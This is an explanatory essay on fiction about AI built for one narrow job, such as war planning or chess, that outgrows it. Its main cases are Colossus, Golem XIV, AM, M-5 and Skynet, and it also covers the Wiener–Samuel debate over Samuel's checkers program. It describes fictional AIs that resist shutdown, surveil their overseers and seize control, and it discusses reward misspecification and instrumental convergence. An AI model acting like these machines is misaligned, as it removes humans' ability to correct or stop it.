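# Fiction about AI built for a narrow purpose that becomes conscious or superintelligent

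## What kind of story is this?

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem describes Golem XIV, a computer that the United States commissions to plan its wars, including nuclear war. At a trial session, Golem explains to a group of military experts, in a long and complicated presentation, that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or America's position in the world. It does not change its mind even when threatened with dismantling.

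Golem belongs to a large family of stories about artificial intelligence in which somebody builds a machine for one job, usually fighting a war or winning a game. The machine becomes self-aware, or far more intelligent than its makers, and then pursues goals they did not choose. The family dates back to at least 1899, when Ambrose Bierce published a tale about a chess-playing automaton, and film studios were still adding to it in 2025. Parts of this plot were familiar enough by 1946 for Murray Leinster to joke about them in "A Logic Named Joe", a comic story about a home computer with too much initiative. In *Computers in Fiction*, the science-fiction scholar H. Bruce Franklin (2000) quotes the narrator's assurance that Joe "ain't like one of these ambitious robots you read about".

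Four things make up the plot:

- an assigned task, meaning the narrow job for which the designers in the story built the machine;
- a growth in ability, whether or not the designers planned it;
- an awakening, the point at which the machine becomes conscious or self-aware;
- conduct nobody ordered.

Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) has all four in a simple form. The authorities of a lunar penal colony install a computer to control the catapult that launches grain shipments towards Earth. It has spare capacity, so they give it other jobs and add more memory and processors. At some point it becomes conscious. The technician who looks after it names it Mike, and Mike helps the colonists win their independence from the authorities.

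Other authors emphasize different parts of this story. Lem's generals want the growth in intelligence and fund it. The film *WarGames* (1983) never establishes that its computer is conscious, and the plot only requires that it learn something. An AI in these stories may commit murder without being ordered to, but it may also refuse to work, form a friendship, or take obedience further than anyone wanted.

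### Intelligence, consciousness, self-awareness and agency

Reviews and plot summaries often lump these four properties together under the word "sentient". In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers complains that people use the word for pleasure and pain, self-consciousness, human-level intelligence and sometimes mere responsiveness. One article he cites applied it to neurons in a dish. The properties are easier to consider one at a time.

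Chalmers roughly defines intelligence as the capacity for sophisticated goal-directed behaviour. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has a good deal of it, but only in one field. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) reserved the word "superintelligence" for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Neither the chess program nor the scientific community meets this definition. The scientific community can do things no single person can, but, as Bostrom points out, nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. His definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would have any experiences.

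Consciousness means having experiences. The usual test comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. Hardly anyone can imagine finding their way by sonar, but most people believe there is something it is like to be a bat and nothing it is like to be a water bottle. Consciousness is in some respects a lower bar than human-level intelligence. Chalmers reports a consensus among researchers that many animals without that level of intelligence are conscious, including cats, mice and maybe fish.

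Self-awareness means representing oneself as a distinct thing with a situation and a future. A warehouse robot has a limited form of it if it tracks its own battery, predicts that it will run out of power before the shift ends and goes to the charger. Whether self-awareness has to involve experience depends on the definition. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey about language models, defines self-consciousness as consciousness turned inward, the realization that one's experience is one's own. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) defines it by function. Under that definition, a model is self-conscious if it can make information available for recall, decisions and reports, and if it monitors its own computations closely enough to tell, to some degree, when they are right. A machine could do both without feeling anything. The functional definition is more useful for reading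 fiction because it can be applied even when the author hasn't settled whether the machine has experiences.

Agency is choosing actions in pursuit of goals. A delivery drone that changes route to avoid a storm has some agency. According to the *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023), some theories hold that consciousness requires agency, while others allow experience to arise from information processing without any sense of control. Everyday speech further blurs the distinction between agency and consciousness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example of a thermostat that switches on the heating once it "finds" the room too cold. People can use that description to predict the thermostat's behaviour well without assuming it has an inner life.

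Authors can hand these properties out separately, and they do:

- Mima, the machine aboard the spaceship in Harry Martinson's verse epic *Aniara* (1956), suffers at what it sees happening on Earth and dies of grief. It has feelings in plenty but no plans, and it never tries to take control of anything.
- Multivac, in Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), has an intellect that outgrows humanity's, and for most of the story it does nothing with it except answer what people ask.
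- Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, war machines programmed to destroy all life, have agency on a grand scale, and the stories work just as well if there is nothing it is like to be one.

L. Frank Baum's copper man Tik-Tok draws the distinction in one of the Oz books. When someone asks whether he is alive, he replies, in the line Franklin quotes, "No, I am only a machine. But I can think and speak and act." Self-awareness alone is harder to find in print, but an invented example would be a torpedo that has an accurate record of its serial number, its position and the minute at which it will explode, but no feelings about any of it, no cleverness and no choice. Lem wanted intelligence without a human sort of self. In remarks on his official website, Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, he recalled concluding, while he wrote Golem's lecture, that a brain can be separated from a personality.

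An awakening is trickier to write than the other parts of the plot, and the philosopher Ned Block's 1995 distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness helps explain why. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises access consciousness as the availability of information for reasoning, reflection and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, Nagel's "something it is like". A scene can show access consciousness by having the computer refer to itself, bring up a remark from last week or change its plan. But an author can only assert that the computer feels anything, either by having it say so or by having a narrator vouch for it.

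In a novel, an AI's moving speech about its inner life often settles whether it is conscious, but outside fiction no narrator can confirm what the AI says. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that he had detected sentience in LaMDA 2, one of the company's language models, and he relied heavily on the model's own statements. Chalmers responds with a small test by Reed Berkowitz, who added the word "not" to Lemoine's leading question and put it to another model, GPT-3. On some runs GPT-3 agreed that it was not sentient, and on another it replied that it was. Chalmers adds that LaMDA had learned from a giant body of text in which people talk about consciousness. Models learn from such text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. A model trained this way will produce a moving speech about its inner life whether or not it has one, so the speech is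 poor evidence.

### Goal kept and goal replaced

A machine can do things nobody ordered in two ways. In **goal kept**, the machine pursues its assigned task by means, or to lengths, that its designers did not want. For example, a computer built to win chess tournaments might have its strongest rival arrested on a false charge the night before the final. It is still trying to win at chess, but by means its designers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. In **goal replaced**, the machine drops its assigned task for an end of its own. The same computer might resign on the fourth move and ask for books on astronomy. The following sections use this distinction to compare the works.

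Colossus, a defence computer that subjugates humanity to prevent war, is the standard example of a machine that keeps its original goal. Golem XIV, which is harmless, is the standard example of one that replaces it. These examples suggest that the two kinds of story can't be told apart by how much harm the machine does.

AI researchers would call either outcome a failure of alignment, meaning that what the AI system pursues doesn't match what its designers or users intend. If the AI keeps its original goal, the designers got what they asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing or left too much unsaid. If the goal is replaced, the AI no longer follows its original instruction, and the author needs to explain where the new goal came from. An AI that keeps its goal also doesn't need to become conscious for the story to work, since a machine with no experiences could frame its rival as readily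 as one that dreaded defeat.

A few machines are hard to classify. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), grew out of systems that three powers had built to fight a world war, and it kills almost everybody. "Goal replaced" seems the right label, because AM keeps five people alive to torture them. This serves no military purpose, and hatred explains it better than the assigned task does. Still, the killing could be read as a continuation of the war against more enemies, and the old task may have supplied AM's methods.

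### Where the boundary runs

Plenty of well-known stories about dangerous machines fall outside this family, because their machines were general or humanlike from the start.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", and its robots do revolt. Franklin points out that they are organic androids, nothing like computers. More importantly, they have no narrow job to outgrow, because the company in the title, Rossum's Universal Robots, sells them as substitutes for human labour in general.

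HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is harder to classify. HAL's job is to run the spacecraft, and it kills most of the crew. But in its first scenes on board, HAL already holds conversations, plays chess and comments on an astronaut's drawings, and later it reads lips. The audience never sees a simpler HAL or an awakening. The trouble starts with contradictory orders, which Franklin describes as conflicts between HAL's "logical essence and a programmed lie". A reader who cares mostly about whether the AI keeps its original goal could reasonably include HAL, since it kills partly to protect the mission.

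Ava, the android in the film *Ex Machina* (2014), is easier to classify. Her inventor set out to make a humanlike mind and brings in a young programmer to judge whether he has succeeded, so consciousness would be the intended result of the project.

All three act in ways nobody ordered, but none of them grows from a narrow machine into something much larger. The stories that do belong here make the odd and interesting claim that a mind with its own purposes can emerge in a machine meant only to do a job.

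### Twelve works

The table lists who builds the machine within the story and gives the machine's name, if it has one, after the title. Franklin dates Bierce's story to 1909, probably because Bierce's collected works began to appear that year, but the *San Francisco Examiner* had printed it in 1899. Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete book in 1981.

| Work and machine | Year | Medium | Builder in the story | Assigned task |
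|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moxon's Master" | 1899 | Short story | Moxon, an inventor | Playing chess |
| *Colossus*: Colossus | 1966 | Novel (film 1970) | US government team under Charles Forbin | Controlling the nuclear arsenal |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*: Mike | 1966 | Novel | Unnamed maker, for the Lunar Authority | Controlling a cargo catapult |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream": AM | 1967 | Short story | American, Soviet and Chinese governments | Fighting a world war |
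| *Golem XIV*: Golem XIV | 1973, 1981 | Book of invented lectures and documents | United States Intellectronical Board | Supreme military strategy |
| *Dark Star*: Bomb 20 | 1974 | Film | Not named | Destroying unstable planets |
| *WarGames*: WOPR | 1983 | Film | Stephen Falken, for the US military | Simulating nuclear war and planning the response |
| *The Terminator*: Skynet | 1984 | Film | Cyberdyne Systems, for the US military | Strategic defence |
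| *Short Circuit*: Number 5 | 1986 | Film | Nova Laboratories | Carrying weapons in battle |
| *Stealth*: EDI | 2005 | Film | Contractor for the US Navy | Flying combat missions |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* and *The Final Reckoning*: the Entity | 2023, 2025 | Films | US government | Sabotaging enemy computer systems |
| *Tron: Ares*: Ares | 2025 | Film | Dillinger Systems | Computer security and soldiering |

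## Why are the machines so often built for war or for games?

Nine of the twelve machines do military or intelligence work, and one plays chess. Part of the reason is that these jobs are useful in a story. A game has a score, so a reader can see at once that the machine has become cleverer than its opponent. A defence computer has weapons, and a government that fears falling behind will keep paying to make it bigger. Writers also had real machines to look at. By the end of the 1950s the US Air Force was running its air defences through computers, and a program at IBM had learned to beat its programmer at checkers (draughts).

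People had treated games as a test of mind for much longer. Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing automaton, built in 1770, toured Europe and America with a human player hidden inside. According to Franklin, the British inventor Robert Willis argued in 1820 that a person had to be inside, because no machine could respond to changes in a game. "Moxon's Master" is a story about a machine that can play chess by itself.

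### SAGE, RAND and a checkers program

On 3 September 1949 an American aircraft landed in Alaska carrying filter papers exposed to the air east of Kamchatka. The radioactive debris on them could only have come from an atomic explosion, so the United States learned that the Soviet Union had the bomb. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, begins with that flight. The Air Force wanted a system that could quickly find Soviet bombers and direct fighters to them.

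Radar stations sent their readings to a direction centre, which Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* describes as a four-storey concrete blockhouse with its own power station. A computer there combined the radar readings with weather reports and other data and displayed the air traffic on screens. An operator pointed a light gun at an aircraft on the screen to give it an identification number. Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* counts 23 linked sites across the United States and Canada. The system could also steer fighters. According to an account on Pocket, the fighter flew on autopilot, with updates from the ground, until the bomber came within range of the fighter's radar. The pilot then took over, chose a weapon, fired and turned away, and the autopilot flew the plane home.

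SAGE was only semi-automatic. People identified the aircraft and a person fired the weapons, so a novelist who wanted a computer that ran a war by itself had to leave those people out. Computer History Wiki's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment* calls it unclear whether the system would have worked in an attack, and by the time it was fully operational, in 1963, the main threat came from missiles. SAGE was no secret, though, and Popular Electronics' *SAGE* had introduced it to hobbyists in 1956.

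The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, took over writing SAGE's software. It also specialised in war-gaming. In some of RAND's games, teams of analysts played rival governments through an invented crisis while referees ruled on which moves were feasible. RAND's mathematicians worked more abstractly, reducing a conflict to a table of each side's options and the payoffs, then calculating the best choice. RAND psychologists also built a mock air-defence station and fed its crew simulated raids. These methods let people rehearse a war that was too destructive to fight. For the mathematical methods, somebody also had to decide in advance what each outcome was worth.

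Arthur Samuel of IBM worked on machine learning in his spare time and published his results in 1959, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He chose a game because it has definite rules and a definite goal, which many real problems lack. His program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. In the version that learned best, the score was a weighted sum:

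score = *cP* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Here *P* is the program's advantage in pieces, and Samuel fixed its weight, *c*, himself. Each *f* measures another feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move. The program picked its 16 features from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied and learned their weights, *w*, by playing against itself.

For this purpose Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for the position with a new score that accounted for later moves. If the scores differed, it adjusted its weights to bring them closer together. Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. When Alpha won often enough, Beta received Alpha's weights. When Alpha kept losing, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring, in case it was stuck with a mediocre way of playing that small adjustments couldn't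 improve. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to beat its programmer.

Samuel also noticed how easily the program could learn to do exactly what its instructions rewarded and still be useless. If he reversed the sign of the piece term, the program would try to lose its pieces and get better at losing them with practice. A footnote describes a subtler problem. Alpha learned by making its earlier and later scores agree, so it could in principle have got perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, whose number never changes. The fixed piece term prevented this.

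The program soon had a better reputation than its play deserved. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's publicity called one of the nation's foremost players. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, found nothing in Nealey's tournament record to justify this. Nealey threw away a drawn game with one bad move, then missed a later blunder by the program. He won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. By then many people believed that computers had solved checkers, so a novelist following the news would have had an exaggerated idea of what the machine could do.

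### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine can produce things its makers did not put in, and that they therefore cannot assume it will always remain under their control. This contradicted a popular belief, which he thought checkers programs had refuted.

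Wiener's argument starts with how a game-playing machine learns. A simple machine has fixed weights for the features of a position, and a human opponent can find its weaknesses. A learning machine changes the weights to fit the past games that were won. Its programmer may then be unable to predict or explain its moves. Wiener noted that such machines could beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours, and concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

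Speed makes this worse. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may not understand what it is doing, or know to switch it off, until it has finished. In Wiener's example from industry, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener then applied the argument to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to practise on war games, as commanders already did, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. A war game needs rules for deciding who has won, and those rules might not match what a country wants. The machine could then choose a policy that wins on points but destroys the country it was meant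 to defend. Wiener advised making sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The later film *WarGames* centres on a computer trained on war games.

Wiener's argument is strong, but he moved quickly from a programmer who can't predict a machine to one who can't control it. Samuel couldn't predict his program's moves, yet he could stop it whenever he liked, and it had no weapons. Wiener recognised that the danger depends on how fast a machine acts and what it is connected to, but we learn little about either from a win at checkers. He also didn't explain how anyone could write a correct rule for victory. And his war machine pursues only the goal it was given. He came closest to describing a machine whose goal is replaced when he compared machines to slaves, whose intelligence makes them both useful and hard to keep obedient.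 But a Greek philosopher enslaved in Rome had purposes of his own before anybody bought him, and Wiener never said where a machine would get them.

Samuel attacked this weak point in his reply that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued, roughly, that apart from occasional malfunctions, only what has gone into a machine can come out of it. Any intentions it seems to have are therefore the programmer's, either stated in advance or derived from the stated ones by rules that the programmer also supplied. The machine can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

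The word "derived" is a problem because it covers results the programmer never wanted. Suppose a general programs a computer to lose as few cities as possible, and it calculates that launching first would achieve this. On Samuel's account, the first strike is an intention derived from the general's own, so the machine has shown no will, even though the general might be horrified. Samuel's reversed sign is a harmless version of the same problem, since a program that gives its pieces away is also following its programmer's instructions exactly.

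His last step is weaker than he seems to have thought. Many philosophers believe that human choices are the product of physical processes, but few of them conclude that people have no will. If a brain can have purposes of its own while obeying the laws of physics, then the fact that a machine obeys a program doesn't settle whether it can have them too. Samuel's position also suited his own kind of program best. In his 1959 paper, he had distinguished it from neural networks, which would start out with random connections and learn by reward and punishment. He thought practical versions of those were a long way off, so a programmer in 1960 could still list every feature the machine was allowed to consider.

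I think Wiener had the stronger argument about the war machine, and Samuel about the slave. A machine without a will can still carry out a badly stated purpose, so Samuel's reply doesn't make a story like *Colossus* less plausible. It is a bigger problem for Golem XIV, because something has to give that machine its new purpose.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he hadn't changed his mind nearly twenty years later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel was commenting on a much calmer paper from 1952, in which Wiener had denied that machines posed the danger of an independent will and blamed "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener's earlier explanation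 fits the bottle factory very well.

### Two brains, one on each side of the ocean

Wiener and Samuel argued about what a machine might do to the people in charge of it, but Lem had already described how those people might give up control themselves. In one conversation in his novel *The Investigation* (1959), a detective story about Scotland Yard's inquiry into corpses that seem to have moved on their own, a character brings up the arms race.

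Both sides improve their weapons until the weapons can't get much better, he says, and then they try to improve the brain that gives the orders. Human brains can't be perfected, so each side builds an electronic strategist. A chess computer that sees ten moves ahead will always beat one that sees eight or nine, so each side tries to build the bigger machine. A bigger machine needs more information, and to plan a war properly it must also plan more and more of the society that will fight it. It will decide where to put the button, whether to change the infantry's uniforms and how much steel to produce. If a parliament stops to debate the money the machine asks for, the enemy may pull ahead, so eventually parliament loses its say. The listener sums up the prediction by saying that humanity will be "pawns manipulated in an eternal game by two mechanical players".

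In this account, frightened people hand over a little more authority at every step, so neither brain has to be conscious, malfunction or want power. It would all still happen even if Samuel is right about the will. Lem's brains get bigger because governments pay for it, whereas in I. J. Good's later idea of an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines.

The chess comparison is the weakest part of Lem's argument. Even at chess, a player who looks further ahead can lose by misjudging the positions that result, and war is much less orderly. Wiener pointed out that Nelson won at sea by judging how inexperienced his opponents were, and that he would have done worse if he had assumed they would always make the best move. A government that understood this might not feel forced to build the larger brain. But the argument mostly depends on governments *believing* that size decides the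 contest, which is plausible because governments have spent a lot of money on weaker beliefs.

### Edwards's Cold War reading

In *The Closed World*, the historian Paul Edwards (1996) places the film of *Colossus* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in the same history as real military computers. He uses "closed-world discourse" to mean a way of thinking in which computers let a central command watch and control the whole globe. He pairs this with "cyborg discourse", which treats both human minds and AI as machines for processing information. In a passage that Jindal quotes in *Book Notes*, Edwards explains that closed-world discourse is about the computer as a tool, while cyborg discourse is about its resemblance to a mind.

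Together, these ideas explain the defence-computer plot, in which generals trust a tool enough to put everything under its command and then discover that it has a mind. The story expresses both Cold War faith in central computer control and fear of it. The fear had real grounds. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, Edwards describes Operation Igloo White, in which the US military used sensors and computers to track movement on the Ho Chi Minh Trail during the Vietnam War. Officials claimed overwhelming success, but independent observers were much more pessimistic.

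The films also changed in a way that fits his reading. Science Fiction Filmsite's *Promise of Science* discusses *Gog* (1954), in which a computer running a secret underground base turns on the staff after foreign saboteurs interfere with it. Samuel could have accepted that plot, since the hostile will belongs to the saboteurs. In the later *Colossus*, there is no sabotage, and the danger comes from a machine the Americans built exactly as they wanted.

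Heinlein's Mike fits Edwards's reading less easily, because his assigned task is moving cargo, but the reading still explains quite a lot. The Lunar Authority has put its telephones, air supply and much else under one computer because that is cheaper than buying several, so it is helpless when the computer sides with the rebels. The rebels even use the cargo catapult as a weapon, throwing rocks at Earth. Heinlein shares the distrust of central authority but makes the central computer the hero, so the reader is meant to welcome the revolt and fear the computer's owners rather than the computer.

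Cold War command explains why Colossus has missiles and a Soviet counterpart, but it fits older and more domestic stories less well. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), one machine looks after everybody on Earth, and civilisation collapses when it breaks down. Forster imagined people handing over too much to a machine decades before the Cold War or electronic computers. Cold War command doesn't explain Leinster's Joe either. He is one household terminal among millions, commands nothing, and belongs to people who only wanted a machine that answered questions. He causes chaos by giving useful advice to everybody who asks, including advice on how to commit murder.

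## What happens when a defence computer takes control?

The two military computers in Lem's *The Investigation* only ever play against each other. But in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, an American defence computer discovers that the Soviet Union has one too and asks for a connection to it. The two machines soon become allies against the people who built them.

### Colossus and Guardian

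In the novel, the United States of North America has spent ten years planning and building Colossus, a computer to control its nuclear arsenal. Colossus is meant to read the intelligence reports, decide whether an attack is coming and fire whatever weapons it considers appropriate. The President is eager to hand over the responsibility, but Charles Forbin, who designed the machine, is less sure. Forbin tells a colleague that *Frankenstein* should be required reading for non-scientists, according to *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019).

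Nobody can reverse the handover. In the film, Colossus sits under the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor, behind a barrier of radiation. Kirkus Reviews quotes the President's announcement to the world in the novel, in which he boasts that "no human being can touch Colossus" and says that the machine feels no fear, hate or envy. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* quotes his last assurance: "Above all it cannot act at all as long as there is no threat."

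Colossus was deliberately built without an off switch. The AI researcher David Pynadath (2007), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, compares it with HAL, which an astronaut can shut down by hand. HAL came from a space programme, whereas Colossus came from a military one whose designers worried about Soviet interference. An enemy who could switch off the computer could attack safely. SFFWorld finds this explanation plausible but not great, and its reviewer would have expected years of testing and numerous safeguards. The designers' real mistake was to guard against sabotage by anyone without considering that they might need to disable the computer themselves.

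Colossus first shows independence by doing its job well. In the film it reports, "There is another system", and gives the location of Guardian, a Soviet defence computer that the CIA had missed. It then seeks a link to Guardian. In the novel it asks for one, and Forbin thinks the request fits the computer's defence mission, although the publisher Hachette Australia says the machine "shouldn't be able to ask at all". In the film it orders the link, and the programmers accuse each other of playing a joke. They ignore the order for half an hour, nothing happens, and they laugh with relief.

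By then they have had a clearer warning, in a scene that *Colossus and the Singularity* reproduces. Forbin runs a diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds, and it finishes in 6.45, at least 170 times faster than expected. He tells the President that the computer's power has grown about 200-fold and that the rest is working normally, apart from the part that imitates human learning. The President approves the link to the Soviet machine anyway, to find out what that machine can do.

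The two computers start with simple arithmetic, move on to calculus and are soon exchanging mathematics that nobody can follow, in a language of their own. The American and Soviet leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the connection. Both machines demand that it be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus launches a missile at a Soviet oil complex and Guardian launches one at an air base in Texas. The leaders then give in, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys the oil complex and a nearby town. The Soviet government blames a meteorite, and the Americans blame a failed missile test.

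Forbin and his Soviet counterpart, Kuprin, try to meet in secret. The machines have Kuprin killed by threatening Moscow, and Colossus puts Forbin under constant surveillance. He gets messages out by persuading Colossus that he needs private nights with a mistress, who is really his colleague Cleo Markham. His allies begin fitting the missiles with fake triggers during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, lets them continue for a while, and then detonates two warheads as a lesson during a worldwide broadcast. In the novel, Colossus punishes the North Americans by destroying Los Angeles.

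### The step nobody ruled out

During the broadcast Colossus defends its rule as the completion of its orders. "The object in constructing me was to prevent war", it says, in a passage that the reviewer Jovial Jay, in *Colossus*, quotes. "This object is attained." TCM's *The Forbin Project* gives most of the rest of the speech, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Colossus exists to prevent war.
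2. People are their own worst enemy, and left alone they will keep starting wars.
3. So preventing war means restraining people, including the people Colossus works for.
4. They will resist, and Colossus will have to kill thousands of them to establish control.
5. This is justified, because it prevents the death of millions later on.

The designers accepted the first step, and the President comes close to the second in his announcement, where he hands the missiles to a machine because people make mistakes that the world can no longer risk. The designers never ruled out the third step. They expected the threat to come from abroad, and didn't tell Colossus that its own government could not be a threat.

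As a safeguard, its builders allowed Colossus to act only if there was a threat, but they let it decide what counted as one. Once it decides that human freedom is a threat to peace, it has permission to act for as long as people are free. The rule limited when Colossus could use its weapons, but not whom it could use them against or what it could demand in return.

A simple rule against attacking North America wouldn't have been enough. In the film, the missile heading for Texas is Guardian's, and in the novel a Soviet missile destroys Los Angeles. Colossus could have obeyed the rule and let its ally launch the missiles. The designers would also have had to forbid Colossus to cause harm through others, and they couldn't have written that rule with Guardian in mind because they didn't know it existed.

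Colossus probably understands what its makers meant, but nothing in its design makes it care. Jovial Jay points out that Forbin warns his colleagues that Colossus takes words literally, and suggests that it took the order to prevent war this way. That doesn't quite explain its behaviour, because Colossus can also tell when someone is being evasive. When it asks how many nights a week Forbin requires sex, he says every night. It replies, in the dialogue on TCM, "Not want. Require", and he settles for four. A machine that can catch this evasion probably also knows that the President didn't want to be its subject.

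The last two steps would have been familiar to both governments. Each had spent years threatening to kill millions of people to prevent a war, and Colossus makes the same threat to both of them. Unlike the governments, the two computers control both arsenals, so they can exchange missiles without any risk that somebody will panic and escalate.

Colossus is mainly a case of an AI keeping its assigned goal. As Cynthia Scott puts it in a short piece on the film, it has to control humanity in order to attain world peace. This reading fits if the assigned task was to prevent war, but destroying Los Angeles is hard to reconcile with a task of defending North America. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* attributes "ambitions of its own" to the computer, and some evidence supports this. Colossus fires its first missile to get a connection back, before it has said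 anything about peace, and it later orders Forbin to build a still more advanced computer. It could want the connection and the new computer for their own sake and use peace as a justification afterwards.

Jones's sequels mostly support the first reading. In Dellinger's account, Forbin helps to disable Colossus five years later with advice from Mars, then learns that the computer had foreseen a Martian attack and was preparing to meet it. Colossus had been doing its defence work all along. In the same book, it tests whether an artist will die to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. That experiment is harder to connect with preventing war, unless a ruler without emotions needs to study those of its subjects.

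### AM

Unlike Jones's machines, which join up to rule people, the ones in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) join up to kill them. The Third World War becomes too complicated for human commanders, so the Americans, Russians and Chinese each build an underground computer to run their part of it. The builders keep adding to the machines until they have honeycombed the planet. Then one of the machines becomes conscious, links itself to the others and uses the data it was given for killing the enemy to kill everyone except five people. When the story begins, it has been torturing them for 109 years.

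Ellison describes the awakening in a few sentences, as a legend that one of the prisoners tells the others, and doesn't mention safeguards. The meaning of the computer's name, AM, changed as the machine developed. It first stood for Allied Mastercomputer, then Adaptive Manipulator, and later Aggressive Menace. Finally the computer took it as a word, the "am" in "I think, therefore I am".

Unlike Colossus, which argues for what it does, AM acts out of hatred, telling the narrator, Ted, "how much I've come to hate you since I began to live". Ted explains that people gave AM a mind but nothing to do with it except fight. It can't move around, explore or belong anywhere. It can remake its prisoners' bodies and create monsters and hurricanes, but it can't stop being a buried war machine, and it takes revenge on the last humans for making it one.

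This makes AM a case of goal replaced. Golem XIV also abandons its military task, but from a lack of interest, whereas AM cares intensely about people and wants them to suffer. Ted is not a fully reliable narrator. He insists that he is the only prisoner whose mind AM hasn't touched, but the way he talks about the others suggests that he is wrong. However, AM's own speech supports what he says about its hatred, and so does the ending. Ted and a fellow prisoner, Ellen, kill the others to end their suffering, and Ted kills Ellen before AM can stop him. AM then turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't kill itself.

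### M-5

In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), the celebrated computer scientist Richard Daystrom has built M-5 to run a starship so that people no longer have to die in space. Starfleet installs it on the *Enterprise*, reduces the crew to 20 and plans to test it in a war game. M-5 controls navigation, engines and weapons, and Captain Kirk is aboard mostly as an observer.

M-5 does well at first. It plans a visit to a planet faster than Kirk does, although it leaves him out of the landing party as non-essential, and it beats two starships in a surprise drill. It also begins shutting down power and life support on unused decks. Then it destroys an unmanned ore freighter that posed no danger. Kirk orders the engineers to disconnect it, but M-5 has protected itself with a force field, and a crewman dies when it draws power straight from the ship's engines.

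Four other starships arrive for the war game and fire at reduced power, as agreed. M-5 fires back at full power, killing 53 people on the *Lexington* and everybody on the *Excalibur*. When Daystrom tells it that these are friendly ships, M-5 answers that its programming includes protection against attack. It then gives Kirk the larger reason: "This unit must survive so man may be protected."

Daystrom wanted M-5 to protect human life and defend its ship. M-5 keeps this goal but goes wrong in how it combines the two parts. It reasons that it can't protect anybody if it is destroyed, so it puts its own survival first and kills hundreds of the people it was supposed to protect. Survival is useful for almost any goal, a point AI researchers discuss under the name instrumental convergence. M-5 has a strict rule against murder, which the designers in Colossus left out, but it doesn't apply the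 rule to its own actions.

M-5 tells Kirk that it cannot murder, because murder is contrary to the laws of man and God. Kirk has it scan the *Excalibur*, where it finds no life, and then asks what the penalty for murder is. M-5 says death, accepts the penalty and shuts itself down. This leaves the *Enterprise* defenceless against the remaining ships, but their commander holds his fire.

The episode traces both the violence and the guilt to Daystrom, who copied patterns from his own brain into M-5's circuits. He became famous very young, has spent years afraid that he would never match his early work, and can't bear to see M-5 fail. He also believes that killing is a sin. M-5 has his conscience as well as his desperation, which is why Kirk's argument works. The same argument would have failed with Colossus, which has already counted the dead and decided that their deaths were justified.

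### Skynet

Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, is the best-known machine of this kind. It says very little in the first two films, where other characters give differing explanations of it.

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from 2029, explains how the defence computers turned on humanity. Cyberdyne Systems built them for the American military, which connected them to everything and trusted them to run it all. According to Reese, people say the system "got smart". It then saw everybody as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided within a microsecond to exterminate them. He doesn't mention anyone trying to switch it off.

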